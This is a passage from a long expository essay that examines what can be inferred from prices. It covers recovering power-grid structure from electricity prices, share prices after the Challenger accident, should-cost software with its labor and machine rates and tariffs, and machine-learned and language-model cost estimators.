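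An analyst who doesn't know **G** faces a harder problem, because any guess at the grid can reproduce the prices exactly if it is paired with the right **S**. For example, a guess that leaves out the line between B and C works if both lines from A are full. Kekatos and colleagues narrow the choice by relying on the fact that, in real grids, most nodes have only a few lines and only a few lines are full at any time. They therefore look for the pair of tables with the most zeros. Prices from a single interval may still fit several grids. The triangle's prices, for instance, also fit a chain in which power reaches B only through C and both lines are full. More intervals help rule out such alternatives if different lines fill up.

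The first test used a standard 14-node grid with 20 lines and simulated prices for one day. Lines reached capacity in 168 of the day's 288 intervals, and the method estimated the grid from those intervals in under a minute on an ordinary computer.

Kekatos, Giannakis and Baldick (2014) used a larger grid, with 30 nodes and 41 lines, in *Online Energy Price Matrix Factorization for Power Grid Topology Tracking*. They simulated prices from real consumption data. Only three lines reached capacity during the 240 usable intervals. They also simulated a month in which two lines were replaced halfway through. The method detected one replacement promptly, but it wrongly reported the other new line before the change and only later corrected its estimate.

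Neither paper gives an error rate. Both compare pictures of the true and estimated grids, which look similar, and the first calls its results "quite encouraging". The tests also favored the method because the simulated prices came from the formula it assumes. In the 30-node test, the researchers assumed they knew the average number of lines per node and used it to choose the method's settings. They left open the question of when prices determine a grid uniquely.

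### Tests on real prices

In *A Holistic Approach to Forecasting Wholesale Energy Market Prices*, Radovanovic, Nesti and Chen (2018) applied the method to real prices from the Southwest Power Pool, which serves 14 American states. They estimated a grid of 929 nodes separately for each of seven consecutive weeks. Between 3% and 6% of the lines identified in one week were missing from the previous week's estimate. This is good evidence that the method finds something stable in the prices, but they had no public map of the grid to check their estimates against, and a mistake repeated every week would look just as stable. They also note that the method can recover only lines affected by congestion.

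Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a better check because they tackled an easier problem. *Unsupervised Congestion Status Identification Using LMP Data* identifies only which lines are full at which times. Each full line produces its own pattern of price differences across the grid. Generators' offers change the size of the pattern but not its proportions, so if C's price is halfway between A's and B's, it stays halfway. When two lines are full, their patterns add together. The method separates the patterns without data on demand or the grid's layout.

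Zheng and colleagues tested the method on one day of Southwest Power Pool prices, covering about 3,300 distinct nodes. Six lines filled up that day, and the operator publishes which ones were full and when. Across 249 intervals with congestion, the method was wrong in eight of 1,494 cases (0.54%). It made no errors on simulated grids of 118 and 200 nodes and was wrong in 0.39% of cases on a 30-node grid. The problem is harder when lines fill up only in combination, because no line's price pattern ever appears alone. The results are convincing evidence that prices contain a record of congestion, but the method recovers only a list of recurring patterns, which is much less information than a map of the grid.

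*Network Structure and its Impact on Commodity Markets* (Birge, 2021) describes a study of the Midcontinent market, whose operator publishes participants' bids, the amounts produced and consumed, and the shadow prices of full lines, as well as electricity prices. The researchers used these data to estimate the hidden limits on the grid, then used those limits to predict prices in 2010 and 2011. The predictions had a 92% correlation with actual prices, but this checks the estimated grid only indirectly. The recovery also assumed data without noise, according to the abstract on the University of Chicago's *Ali Hortacsu* page.

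### What made recovery possible

One requirement is many observations under varied conditions, and Birge states it precisely for the Midcontinent study. If *K* is the number of limits that ever affect prices, each location has *K* + 1 unknowns: its effect on each limit, and a factor for power lost in transmission. The grid can be identified if the data provide enough independent equations to determine all the unknowns. With six limits, about seven intervals could be enough if conditions differ enough between them, but additional intervals with the same prices would add no information.

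The formula behind the prices was also known. Electricity is unusual because the operator calculates each price with a program whose general form is public, so an analyst needs to find only the missing numbers. This is usually called inverse optimization. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes its use in both directions, to infer grid limits where bids were public and producers' bids where the limits were public. *Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Marginal Offer Price Recovery in Electricity Markets* (2023) lists several studies that recovered offer prices by assuming that everything else was known. Later work has also inferred line capacities and, with data on demand and production, generators' costs, according to *Generator Cost Coefficients Inference Attack via Exploitation of Locational Marginal Prices* (2025).

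Kekatos and colleagues designed a method specifically to recover a grid's structure from electricity prices. They built in a preference for grids with few lines, and without it the same prices would have fitted any grid.

Analysts can still infer something from a weaker formula. Birge's second example is gasoline in the southeastern United States, where no central program sets prices. The analysis assumes a competitive market, in which prices in two cities can differ by no more than the cost of transport unless a route is full. For the 2016 disruption of the Colonial Pipeline, the model showed large and lasting surcharges in Nashville and Atlanta but little effect in Virginia and northern North Carolina. Birge suggests that the less affected areas may have had other sources of supply, such as another pipeline. This conclusion is plausible but much less precise than an estimate of a line's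 reactance, and the analysts already knew about the disruption.

### Share prices after the Challenger accident

Share prices have no known formula to work backwards from, but they sometimes seem to reveal a hidden cause very quickly. The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on January 28, 1986. A presidential commission took more than four months to conclude that seals in the booster rockets, made by Morton Thiokol, had failed in the cold. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) found that investors had singled out the company by the end of the first day.

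| Contractor | Role in the shuttle program | Share price by 12:36 p.m. | Return for the day | Share of sales to NASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | −6.0% | −11.9% | 18.2% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | −4.8% | −2.1% | 8.5% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | −8.1% | −3.3% | 11.0% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | −1.8% | −2.5% | 11.9% |

Morton Thiokol depended more on NASA than the others, but Maloney and Mulherin estimate that this would explain a fall of only about 4.5%. The company lost about $200 million in market value, close to their later estimate of what the accident cost it in settlements, repair work done without profit and lost contracts. *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, a separate study of NASA contractors, also concludes that the market identified Morton Thiokol, but doesn't time this more precisely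 than within days.

The prices were harder to interpret at the time. An early sign came 13 minutes after the explosion, when heavy selling halted trading in Morton Thiokol on the New York Stock Exchange. But by the time Thiokol's shares next traded, at 12:36 p.m. on another exchange, Martin Marietta, which made the fuel tank, had fallen further, so someone judging by price alone might have blamed the tank.

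A NASA analyst had warned about the seals in July 1985, and Morton Thiokol engineers had recommended postponing the launch that morning. Maloney and Mulherin suspect that such knowledge reached the market through trading, but they found no trades by company insiders that day and could not identify the informed traders. Junior managers and engineers did not have to report their trades.

If this explanation is right, the prices reflected what traders knew. To recover that knowledge from the prices, an observer had to know about the accident, compare four companies and know what each had made. Even then, the prices did not point to the seals. Analysts at several brokerages called the fall in Morton Thiokol's shares an overreaction. One accident cannot show how often markets identify the right company.

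### What an ordinary cost minimizer has

The bracket program meets none of the conditions for recovering a grid. It has only one price for each metal, no formula for how the aluminium price is set, and no method for inferring causes.

A program that runs an electric furnace when power is cheap comes closer to being able to recover the grid's structure. With a new price every five minutes, it receives more than 100,000 a year, and its designers could give it the general form of the operator's calculation. But if it receives prices only for its own node, it can't compare prices between nodes to infer the grid's layout. Even if it received prices from every node, a furnace too small to affect them would need only the price at its own. If the operator announces tomorrow's prices today, a map of the grid would not improve the furnace's schedule.

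A map of the grid could help the program if it had to forecast prices. Radovanovic and colleagues built a forecasting method around their estimated grid, adding data on regional demand and types of generation. They compared its next-day predictions with those of Genscape, a commercial service, and with a baseline that repeated the price from 24 hours earlier.

| Forecast | Southern hub, average error | Southern hub, median error | Northern hub, average error | Northern hub, median error |
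|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method using the estimated grid | 25.4% | 15.8% | 36.9% | 17.4% |
| Genscape | 21.7% | 11.2% | 28.2% | 13.7% |
| Price 24 hours earlier | 31.1% | 12.9% | 50.0% | 16.2% |

The grid-based method had a lower average error than repeating the earlier price but a higher median error, which suggests that it mainly avoided some large mistakes. The method also used other data, so the grid accounts for only part of the improvement in average error. A furnace program would probably gain only modestly from learning the grid, while companies that bid to influence power prices have more to gain.

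A neural network trained to forecast prices at many nodes would have plenty of observations, and its training would somewhat favor learning structure, but nobody would have given it the formula. It might learn only that certain prices rise together in fixed proportions, like the patterns Zheng and colleagues detect. That would improve its forecasts without revealing the grid's layout, much as the network trained on planetary orbits predicted them well without learning Newton's law. Even a map of the power lines would contain very little information about people. Generators' offers would contain more, since companies choose them, but inferring the offers usually requires knowing the grid first.

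The furnace program has the prices at its own node and can calculate the cheapest hours to run. Someone with a long record of prices from many nodes, the operator's formula and a method designed for the task could estimate the parts of the grid that congestion affects. The program doesn't have that method or need it to schedule the furnace, and it has no information about why people want the power.

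## Should-cost software and the wages, energy and interest rates inside a part's price

A furnace program can run on electricity prices alone, but the cost of a machined part also depends on wages, payroll taxes, rent, interest and metal. Manufacturers estimate that cost with should-cost models, which calculate what a part should cost from material, machine time, labor and overhead. Some of these models use large tables of economic data. The way engineers connect a model to a design optimizer determines how much of that data the optimizer receives.

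Designers use should-cost models to compare shapes, materials and processes. In *Should Costing*, Mandolini, Favi and Germani say that design decisions determine almost 80% of a product's final cost. They accept errors of up to 20% in a designer's estimate, but generally no more than 5% once production engineers have worked out the manufacturing steps.

Buyers use the same estimates to negotiate. *Should-cost modeling for everyone* (Günthner, Mohr and colleagues, 2018) describes a company with more than 40,000 designs for machined metal parts. In a sample, the gap between the purchase price and the modeled cost averaged about 40% and ranged from 2% to 95%. When the company asked for new bids with target prices from the model, the best bids averaged more than 40% below what it had been paying. McKinsey, a consultancy that sells such models, published the account. The lower bids show that suppliers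 had room to cut their prices, but they don't prove that the modeled costs were accurate.

The gap arises because a should-cost model doesn't start from the part's market price. In software from aPriori, a Massachusetts company, the supplier's profit margin is zero unless the customer enters one, according to the company's *Part Details and Assembly Details*. The estimate therefore leaves out how much the supplier thinks it can charge and how badly it wants the order. A buyer can learn something about both by comparing the estimate with a quote, but an optimizer that receives only the estimate cannot.

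### From a drawing to a cost

A patent by Philpott, Rishel and colleagues (2016), *Template framework for automated process routing*, which aPriori owns, describes how software can get from a drawing to a cost:

1. The software reads the part's geometry from the design file, including its volume, surface area, holes and bends. It also takes in the material, the number of parts and the place of manufacture.
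2. It sets out the alternative sequences of processes, or routings, that might make the part, and discards those that wouldn't work.
3. It adds up the cost of every step in each remaining routing.
4. It selects the cheapest routing.

The cost of a step depends mainly on time. Estimators typically multiply machining time by an hourly rate, as *Machine Learning-Based Manufacturing Cost Prediction from 2D Engineering Drawings via Geometric Features* (2025) explains before fitting a model to past data instead. aPriori's software keeps separate times for the machine and its operator. Leaving out setup, tooling and transport, the cost of a design *d* is

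*C*(*d*) = minimum over routings of [material + Σ (labor rate × labor time + machine rate × machine time)]

where the sum covers the steps in a routing. The cost function thus contains an optimizer of its own. If wages rise, it may move a part from one process to another, and a design optimizer that receives only the final cost will have no sign of the change.

### What goes into an hourly rate

The rates come from tables. aPriori's *Regional Data Libraries* describes economic data for 93 regions, which the company updates four times a year. In 2022 there were 79 regions and two updates a year, according to an earlier edition. Most of the wages, insurance factors, electricity prices and material prices come from the consultancy Kerkhoff, and the interest rates come from the World Bank and the OECD.

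aPriori gives this formula for labor:

labor rate = direct wage × direct benefits factor × social insurance factor

The wage depends on the region, the industry and the skill a process usually requires. Each of the 93 regions has nine wage grades for each of six industries, such as aerospace and medical devices. That makes 5,022 wages, in addition to a general set. The benefits factor covers payments such as holiday pay and commuting allowances. The social insurance factor covers payroll taxes, pensions, health and unemployment insurance, and severance pay.

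For a machine, the company's formulas are

machine rate = (depreciation + interest + maintenance + energy) / annual hours
interest = ½ × (machine cost + salvage value) × interest rate
energy = machine power × annual hours × electricity price
annual hours = shifts per day × hours per shift × days per week × weeks per year × share of time in use

Customers can add supplies to the machine rate. The working week and typical holidays vary by region, and longer holidays raise a machine's hourly cost because they spread the same depreciation and interest over fewer hours.

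Another rate covers rent and support staff. If one quality inspector looks after 20 machines, each machine is charged 5% of the inspector's salary. The software estimates heating, water and general electricity as percentages of the rent, so the calculated heating bill rises with rents even if fuel prices stay the same. An optimizer that uses this rate is therefore responding partly to aPriori's approximations.

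### The same part under different laws

A hypothetical part shows how law and policy affect its cost. The operator earns $25 an hour, with a benefits factor of 1.10 and a social insurance factor of 1.20, so labor costs $33.00 an hour. The machine costs $200,000, lasts ten years and has no salvage value. It runs 4,000 hours a year and draws 15 kilowatts. The interest rate is 5%, and annual maintenance costs 4% of the purchase price. Each part takes six minutes to make and uses $2 of metal bar. In the second column of figures, the social insurance factor rises to 1.45 and the price of electricity rises from $0.12 to $0.25 per kilowatt-hour.

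| | Original laws and prices | Higher payroll charges and electricity price |
|---|---|---|
| Labor, per hour | $33.00 | $39.88 |
| Depreciation, per year | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Interest, per year | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Maintenance, per year | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Energy, per year | $7,200 | $15,000 |
| Machine, per hour | $10.05 | $12.00 |
| Cost of the part | $6.31 | $7.19 |

Now suppose the designer could start from a casting already close to the final shape, which costs $4.40 and needs only three minutes of machining. At the original rates the finished part costs $6.55 this way, so an optimizer chooses the bar. At the higher rates it costs $6.99, and the optimizer chooses the casting. Payroll law and energy policy have changed the best design, although neither appears in the optimizer's problem. The choice depends only on whether labor and machine together cost more than $48 an hour.

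The software's formula also affects the result. aPriori's *Economic Updates* (2026), the notes to its June release, adds the two labor factors instead of multiplying them. This would make labor $32.50 an hour and the bar part five cents cheaper.

The June notes also give average rates for each region. The last two columns of the table below apply the total rate to the invented part, on the assumption that the bar and the casting cost the same everywhere.

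| Region | Labor, per hour | Machine, per hour | Rent and support, per hour | Total, per hour | Part from bar | Part from casting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | $2.01 | $33.69 | $2.11 | $37.81 | $5.78 | $6.29 |
| India | $1.95 | $37.34 | $2.39 | $41.67 | $6.17 | $6.48 |
| China | $11.81 | $34.04 | $6.42 | $52.27 | $7.23 | $7.01 |
| Turkey | $5.17 | $90.01 | $4.67 | $99.84 | $11.98 | $9.39 |
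| United States | $40.44 | $45.91 | $19.48 | $105.84 | $12.58 | $9.69 |

The bar is cheaper in Vietnam and India, and the casting is cheaper in the other three. Turkey's machine rate of $90.01 is the highest of any region, followed by Argentina's at $85.35 and Italy's at $64.32. aPriori uses the same machines and machine properties everywhere, so the difference probably comes from interest, electricity or working hours. Turkey and Argentina have both had very high interest rates in recent years. At 40% interest, the invented machine would cost $18.80 an hour instead of $10.05. Someone who knew the formulas and some recent economic history could make a good guess at the cause, but an optimizer given only Turkey's rate could not.

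### Totals, rates and tables

Autodesk added aPriori's cost estimates to its generative-design software, with a limited connection between the two. aPriori's *Fusion 360 Gets Stronger and Smarter With a New Manufacturing Extension* announced that each of the hundreds of designs in a study would receive a range of manufacturing costs. The user enters the expected annual production volume and gets back an expected part cost, as Autodesk employee dvd.mlm explains in *Generative Design Outcome Cost Estimation*. In a study from aPriori, Bligh (2020) used an outside optimizer to run the costing software automatically over different tolerances and manufacturing options, with cost as the main measure.

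Duggan (2019), in *Complexity, Performance, and Cost*, writes that cost estimates extend design optimization into finance and suggests that engineers might need to brush up on economics. Their optimizers may not need to, because the economics can stay inside the costing software. What the optimizer receives when the laws change in the invented example depends on the connection:

| What the software passes on | What changes for the optimizer |
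|---|---|
| Total cost | The bar part rises from $6.31 to $7.19 |
| Hourly rates | Labor rises from $33.00 to $39.88 and the machine from $10.05 to $12.00 |
| Full tables | The social insurance factor rises from 1.20 to 1.45 and electricity from $0.12 to $0.25 |

An optimizer that is given only the total for one design cannot distinguish higher payroll charges from higher metal prices. It can learn more by trying other designs. At the original rates, an extra minute of machining on the same bar adds 72 cents, so labor and machine together cost about $43 an hour.

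Hourly rates can also reveal the price of electricity. Suppose a second machine has the same price and maintenance but draws 35 kilowatts instead of 15. Its rate is $12.45, which is $2.40 more for 20 extra kilowatts, so electricity must cost $0.12 per kilowatt-hour. As with the electricity grids, this works because the formula is public and the analyst has several prices to compare.

The same method cannot recover the wage. A $25 wage with factors of 1.10 and 1.20 gives a labor rate of $33.00, and so does a $30 wage with a combined factor of 1.10. Any given design costs the same in both cases, so testing more designs cannot show which wage was used.

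A raise to $30.21 would increase the labor rate to $39.88, just as the new payroll charges do. The optimizer would choose the same part after either change, so under Wentworth's test it shows no knowledge of which one happened. The costing software stores the difference, as a factor of 1.20 in one case and 1.45 in the other. A developer who wants to keep such facts out of an AI system could therefore leave the tables in separate software and give the system only totals or rates.

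This separation is weaker if the optimizer can change the software's settings. aPriori lets customers edit all the data in its libraries, and a program with the same access could raise one entry at a time and measure the effect on cost. The place of manufacture is even easier to vary because every costing run requires one, as aPriori notes in a podcast on tariffs. An optimizer that can choose the location could list its part's cost in 93 regions, and would then represent where production is cheap without representing the reasons for the differences.

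Even the full tables explain little about people. A program that only does arithmetic would use the social insurance factor the same way if its column were called *x*7. A language model could connect the column's name with what it had learned about pensions and unemployment, and might then reason about why the factor had changed. So if a domain-restricted system has to work with the tables directly, its developer could at least remove the column names.

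### Rate changes that mislead

A change in a labor rate doesn't always reflect a change in local wages. In aPriori's June 2026 release, Hungary's average labor rate rose by 5.4%, exactly as much as the forint had gained against the dollar. aPriori stores its data in dollars and had collected no new Hungarian wages, so the exchange rate alone caused the increase. Mexico's labor rate rose by 20.5% even though the peso fell slightly, so the increase must have come from new wage data or a change in the insurance factor. An optimizer could distinguish these cases if it received exchange rates along with labor rates, but not from labor rates alone.

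Some changes in the data come from aPriori's own revisions. Its labor rates for China fell by about 17% in September 2025 because the company found that it had been counting some benefits twice, according to aPriori's *What's New in Regional Data Libraries 2025-09* (2025). The world average price of polypropylene in its tables rose by 173.7% in June 2026. aPriori's *What's New in Regional Data Libraries 2026-06* (2026) attributes large changes in some plastic prices to new data sources and regional price indices.

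A design optimizer would respond to the corrected Chinese rates just as it would to a real fall in wages. That is reasonable for choosing a part if the new figures are more accurate. But a system that used the history of these rates to learn about the Chinese economy would wrongly infer that labor costs had suddenly dropped.

### Adding a tariff

Where a part is made determines how a tariff enters its cost. aPriori's *Tariff Mastery* (2025) explains that a duty on an imported part goes on top of its purchase price. If an American factory makes the part from imported steel or aluminium, a duty on the metal affects only the material cost, so the company needs to know how much metal each product uses.

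Until April 2026, US metal tariffs on many products made from steel, aluminium or copper applied only to the value of the metal inside. Under a proclamation of April 2, they apply to the product's full customs value (White & Case, *United States modifies steel, aluminum, and copper Section 232 tariffs*, 2026).

This change can alter a design even if the duty rate stays the same. Suppose an American company imports the hypothetical part from the country with the higher payroll charges, the duty is 25%, and the whole price of the bar or casting counts as the value of the metal.

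| | Part from bar | Part from casting |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | $7.19 | $6.99 |
| 25% of the metal's value | $7.69 | $8.09 |
| 25% of the full value | $8.98 | $8.74 |

A duty on the metal favors the bar because the casting costs more to buy. A duty on the full value raises both costs by the same proportion, so the casting remains cheaper.

Under the new rules, the duty applies to products outside the customs chapters that cover the metals themselves only if the metal makes up at least 15% of the weight, according to Livingston's *New assessment rules for steel, aluminum, copper + derivatives imports* (2026). At the same illustrative rate, the duty on a one-kilogram pump worth $40 would be $10 with 150 grams of metal and zero with 149. If costing software applied this rule, an optimizer could find the jump by trying different designs and remove the gram that triggers the duty, without representing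 the threshold as a law.

A design optimizer connected to should-cost software has the total costs of its designs, or the hourly rates behind them, and can respond correctly when payroll law or energy policy changes those figures. Someone with the rates for several machines and aPriori's formulas could calculate the price of electricity, and someone with the full tables could often trace a change to wages, insurance or exchange rates. The optimizer has no record of which of these changed unless it receives those tables, and even then it lacks the supplier's margin and the reasons for any law.

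## Cost estimators trained on past prices

Should-cost software stores wages, interest rates and electricity prices in labeled tables, but a learned cost estimator does not. Engineers train it on past parts and their costs, and it then predicts the cost of a new part, usually from its shape. Past wages and metal prices affected every cost in the training data, so the model could in principle learn a good deal about the economy. What it learns depends mostly on what else the data record about each part.

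### Predicting cost from a drawing

In *Machine Learning-Based Manufacturing Cost Prediction from 2D Engineering Drawings via Geometric Features*, Arıkan, Özönder and colleagues trained cost estimators on 13,684 drawings of car suspension and steering parts. The parts fall into 24 product groups, such as ball joints and control arms, and cost between €0.50 and €50 each. A program extracts each drawing's lines, circles, arcs, ellipses and free-form curves, along with its dimensions, tolerances and material labels. It condenses these into about 200 numbers, including the longest dimension, the average arc angle and a measure of how much the drawing's arcs differ from those typical of its product group.

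The estimators are boosted decision trees, with a separate model for each group. A decision tree sorts parts by a series of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the largest diameter exceeds some value, and assigns an average cost to the parts sorted together. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors.

Arıkan and colleagues tried three versions of the method on every group. Average errors ranged from 3.9% to 18.5%, but the highest was 15.3% when only the best version for each group was counted. The two lowest errors came from very small groups, with test sets of only about 14 and five drawings. In the six groups with more than 1,000 drawings, the best errors were between 5.0% and 12.5%, well below the 20% error that engineers accept in a designer's early estimate.

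The longest dimension and the measurements of arcs ranked high across the product groups. For link stabilizers, the rods that connect a car's anti-roll bar to its suspension, the number of ellipses had the largest average effect on predicted cost. TPU, a plastic, consistently raised the prediction. Arıkan and colleagues suggest that ellipses indicate complicated shapes, which take longer to machine. That may be right, but a circle seen from an angle is also drawn as an ellipse, so the count depends partly on which views the drafter included. A design optimizer that could edit the drawing might lower the predicted cost by deleting a view, without changing the part.

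The 200 numbers don't include a supplier, date or place. The costs come from past production records, which the researchers adjusted for inflation before training. This removes the general rise in prices but not changes in one price relative to others. Suppose steel has risen by 40% since an old part was made and the inflation index by 15%. After the adjustment, the steel in the old part is still priced about 18% below the same steel today. Because the model has no dates, it cannot separate old parts from new ones, and its estimates reflect a steel price somewhere between the two.

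The paper defines its target as manufacturing cost, but its introduction recommends learning from past sales prices because they include indirect costs. Sales prices also include the seller's profit, so a model trained on them would learn something about how the seller sets prices.

### Catalog prices as a substitute for cost

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Manufacturing Cost Estimation and Machining Feature Visualization*, Yoo and Kang (2020) had earlier trained a neural network directly on prices. They collected 1,006 machined parts from the online catalog of MiSUMi, a components supplier. The network takes each part's shape as a grid of 32 × 32 × 32 cells, its volume, and one of 13 material labels. They set aside a fifth of the parts for testing and compared different combinations of inputs.

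| Inputs | Average error |
|---|---|
| Material and volume, without shape | 48.1% |
| Shape | 42.8% |
| Shape and volume | 41.1% |
| Shape and material | 21.3% |
| Shape, material and volume | 8.8% |

Adding a part's volume to the network's inputs barely reduces the error when the network has only the shape, but cuts it by more than half when the network also has the material. This is probably because the cost of the metal in a part is its volume times a price that depends on the material. If so, the network has learned something like a price for each metal from the catalog, without being given a price list. That price would also reflect differences in machining cost, because stainless steel is harder to cut than aluminium.

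Yoo and Kang then calculated which regions of a shape most influenced the predicted price and displayed them as heat maps. The maps highlighted holes, edges and gear teeth, although nobody had labeled these features in the training data. The predicted price also rose as a pocket deepened from 10 to 30 mm and fell as the rounding of its corners grew from 3 to 13 mm. Both results match machining practice, because deep cuts make the tool vibrate and wider corners allow a larger tool that finishes sooner.

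Yoo and Kang conclude from this that the network learned about machining difficulty without being taught about it. Their evidence is a set of selected examples with no overall score, and they planned simulations and interviews with machinists as a further check. The examples are still a good indication that training on prices can teach a model about what causes them, though the causes this network learned were all visible in the shape of the part.

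The study used price as a substitute for cost by assuming that cost is a fixed share of price. If that share is *k*, then

log(price) = log(cost) − log(*k*)

The best version of the network predicts the logarithm of price, so if the seller's profit were a fixed share of every price, it would shift every prediction by the same amount. But if a catalog seller takes a larger share on gears than on shafts, the network would learn that gear teeth are expensive, and a heat map would highlight them just as it would if the extra money went to the machinist.

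### Why market conditions end up in the constants

A model trained to minimize squared error, as most of Arıkan and colleagues' were, learns a conditional average. Write *x* for the inputs that describe a part, *C* for its cost and *m* for the model's prediction. The expected squared error is

E[(*C* − *m*)² | *x*] = Var(*C* | *x*) + (E[*C* | *x*] − *m*)²

The variance is the same whatever the model predicts, so the best prediction is E[*C* | *x*], the average cost of parts with those inputs. (Yoo and Kang's best network minimized absolute error, which leads to the median instead.) If *z* stands for market conditions that the inputs leave out, this average is

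E[*C* | *x*] = Σ *P*(*z* | *x*) × E[*C* | *x*, *z*]

where the sum runs over all the conditions in the data. Training rewards the model for getting the total right and gives it no reason to work out the separate terms.

A hypothetical example illustrates the loss. Two regions make the same kind of part from metal that costs $2 a kilogram. Labor costs $3 a part in region A and $7 in region B.

| Mass of part | Cost in region A | Cost in region B |
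|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | $5 | $9 |
| 2 kg | $7 | $11 |
| 3 kg | $9 | $13 |

Fitting a linear regression without a region column, and then with a column *B* that is 1 for parts from region B and 0 otherwise, gives

cost = 5 + 2 × mass
cost = 3 + 2 × mass + 4 × *B*

Without the column, the constant of 5 is the average of the two labor costs. The regression predicts $9 for a 2 kg part, which is wrong for both regions. Two regions that both paid $5 would produce the same line, so the two labor costs can't be recovered from it. Adding the column lets the regression represent and use the $4 gap.

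The column would be useless if all the parts came from region A, because it would contain only zeros. The regression would then be 3 + 2 × mass, and its constant could equally be $3 in wages or $2 in wages and $1 in rent. Arıkan and colleagues' data may be close to this case. Two of the researchers work at Teknorot, a Turkish maker of car parts. If all the costs come from its factories, Turkish wages affect all of them, but the data can't be used to determine what the same shape would cost in another country.

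A date column would let the regression estimate how costs changed over time. A supplier column would give each supplier its own constant, equal to how much more or less it charges than the others for a part of the same mass. This constant would provide a little information about the supplier as an organization, but the regression could not distinguish inefficiency from a large profit.

Leaving out a column doesn't reliably keep its information out of the model. Suppose region A makes only the 1 kg and 2 kg parts, and region B makes only parts of 3 kg and 4 kg. The four costs are $5, $7, $13 and $15, and the best line through them is

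cost = 1 + 3.6 × mass

Metal now appears to cost $3.60 a kilogram because region B's higher labor cost is included in the apparent price of mass. A design program that used this line would accept up to $3.60 of extra work to remove a kilogram of metal worth $2. The car parts, designed for 30 car makers, could have a similar problem. If those companies have different drawing habits and order different quantities, the shapes in a drawing may partly act as a proxy for the customer.

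A cost estimator can keep wages out of its model by predicting something other than money. *CAD-feature enhanced machine learning for manufacturing effort estimation* (2026) describes a model for sheet-metal parts. Its industrial training data are bending times measured on the production floor. A company can multiply the predicted time by its current hourly rate, so the model doesn't have to change when pay rises.

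A model that predicts costs in money has to be retrained as prices change. Arıkan and colleagues rely on periodic retraining, and until it happens, a rise in steel prices has no effect on their model's predictions. An outside analyst could run last year's model and this year's on the same drawings to estimate how much costs had changed for each kind of part. If costs had risen faster for TPU parts than for steel ones, that would suggest a change affecting plastics, but it wouldn't identify the cause.

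### Predicting what a buyer will accept

Xometry (2026), an online marketplace for custom-made parts, announced a pricing model in March with a different target, the rate at which quotes become orders. Customers upload a design and receive an instant quote, and Xometry then passes the work to one of its suppliers. The new "conversion rate model" combines the part's geometry, the options in the quote and the customer's history to build a price-response function for every quote.

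A price-response function gives the probability that a buyer accepts at each possible price. Xometry has not published how it chooses a price from this function, but the textbook method is easy to describe. If the supplier charges *c* and the buyer accepts a price *p* with probability *Q*(*p*), the marketplace chooses *p* to maximize its expected profit,

(*p* − *c*) × *Q*(*p*)

Suppose two companies upload the same bracket, which a supplier will make for $60. The first is certain to accept a quote of $100, and its probability of accepting falls linearly to zero at $200. The second is in a hurry, and its probability falls linearly from certainty at $150 to zero at $300. In both cases, the price that maximizes expected profit is halfway between the supplier's charge and the lowest price the buyer is certain to refuse, so the companies receive quotes of $130 and $180. The $50 difference comes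 entirely from how the pricing model represents the buyers.

A cost estimator trained on past prices is a human model in the sense relevant to domain-restricted systems, because it represents how people behave. But it is a very narrow one, because a curve can show that a customer tolerates high prices without containing anything about the missed deadline or nervous manager that might explain why.

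Xometry's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, indicates how much data such a model could use. The marketplace had 81,821 active buyers and 4,996 active suppliers, and its software learns from quotes, orders, supplier performance and customer behavior. The company was investing in a pricing engine that would calibrate "customer- and category-level price sensitivity". By the March announcement, it had tested the new models on users and was extending them to more American customers, partly to increase revenue per user. It called the tests successful but published no results, so outsiders can't judge how well the models predict buyers' behavior.

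Unlike Yoo and Kang's network, this model also uses each customer's history, but the more important difference is that it predicts whether a customer will accept a price, not what the part costs to make. Knowing that a customer is in a hurry helps a great deal in predicting acceptance, but it helps in predicting manufacturing cost only if the hurry changes how the factory makes the part. Both models could start from the same drawing, and an outsider might describe both as software that prices machined parts.

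Such quotes would also affect a design optimizer used by the buyer. In the example, a change to the bracket that saves the supplier $10 lowers the quote by only $5, so the optimizer gets a weaker signal about production costs. If a later researcher trained an estimator on many such quotes without a column identifying the customer, its constants would reflect the average buyer's willingness to pay as well as wages and the price of metal.

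### Estimators built on language models

Unlike a boosted tree, which starts with no information about the economy, a language model starts with whatever it learned from its training text, and some developers deliberately use that knowledge. In one experiment, *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) instructs a language model to estimate a product's price from "general market knowledge", considering the brand, customer ratings and how companies typically position that type of product.

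Language models can also predict a full range of likely prices instead of just an average. In *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a fairly small model, Mistral-7B, to do this from a written description. It clearly outperformed traditional methods on three datasets. For the 2 kg part made in two regions, an ideal model of this type would predict costs of $7 and $11, where the regression gives only $9. This would show that some hidden condition changes the cost by $4, but not what the condition is.

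Prices of second-hand goods depend on wear and change quickly. *LLP* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, that looks up comparable products before suggesting a price. The paper criticizes ordinary regression for relying on a fixed relationship between products and prices and for missing sellers' informal descriptions of an item's condition. Because the system looks up market information when it prices an item, new listings can change its suggestions without retraining. It also has to interpret how people describe their belongings, which an estimator for steering parts doesn't need to do.

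Language models need more than general knowledge to estimate costs precisely. *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026) tested them on estimating the cost of ingredients for 1,427 chemical reactions. The models could search a fixed snapshot of 230,775 supplier quotes. They had to identify each chemical, choose a pack of the right size and purity, and add up the costs. The best model came within 25% of the correct answer on 50.6% of reactions, compared with 66.9% for people. Models that hardly used the lookup tools scored close to zero, including specialized chemistry models that were good at identifying the ingredients.

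The models may have known something about chemical prices despite those low scores. The correct answer depends on a fixed rule for choosing packs, so even an experienced chemist could not give it from memory, and some of the models were also poor at following instructions. The scores suggest that an agent doing this work gets most of its useful price information from the quotes. Newer models would probably use the quotes better.

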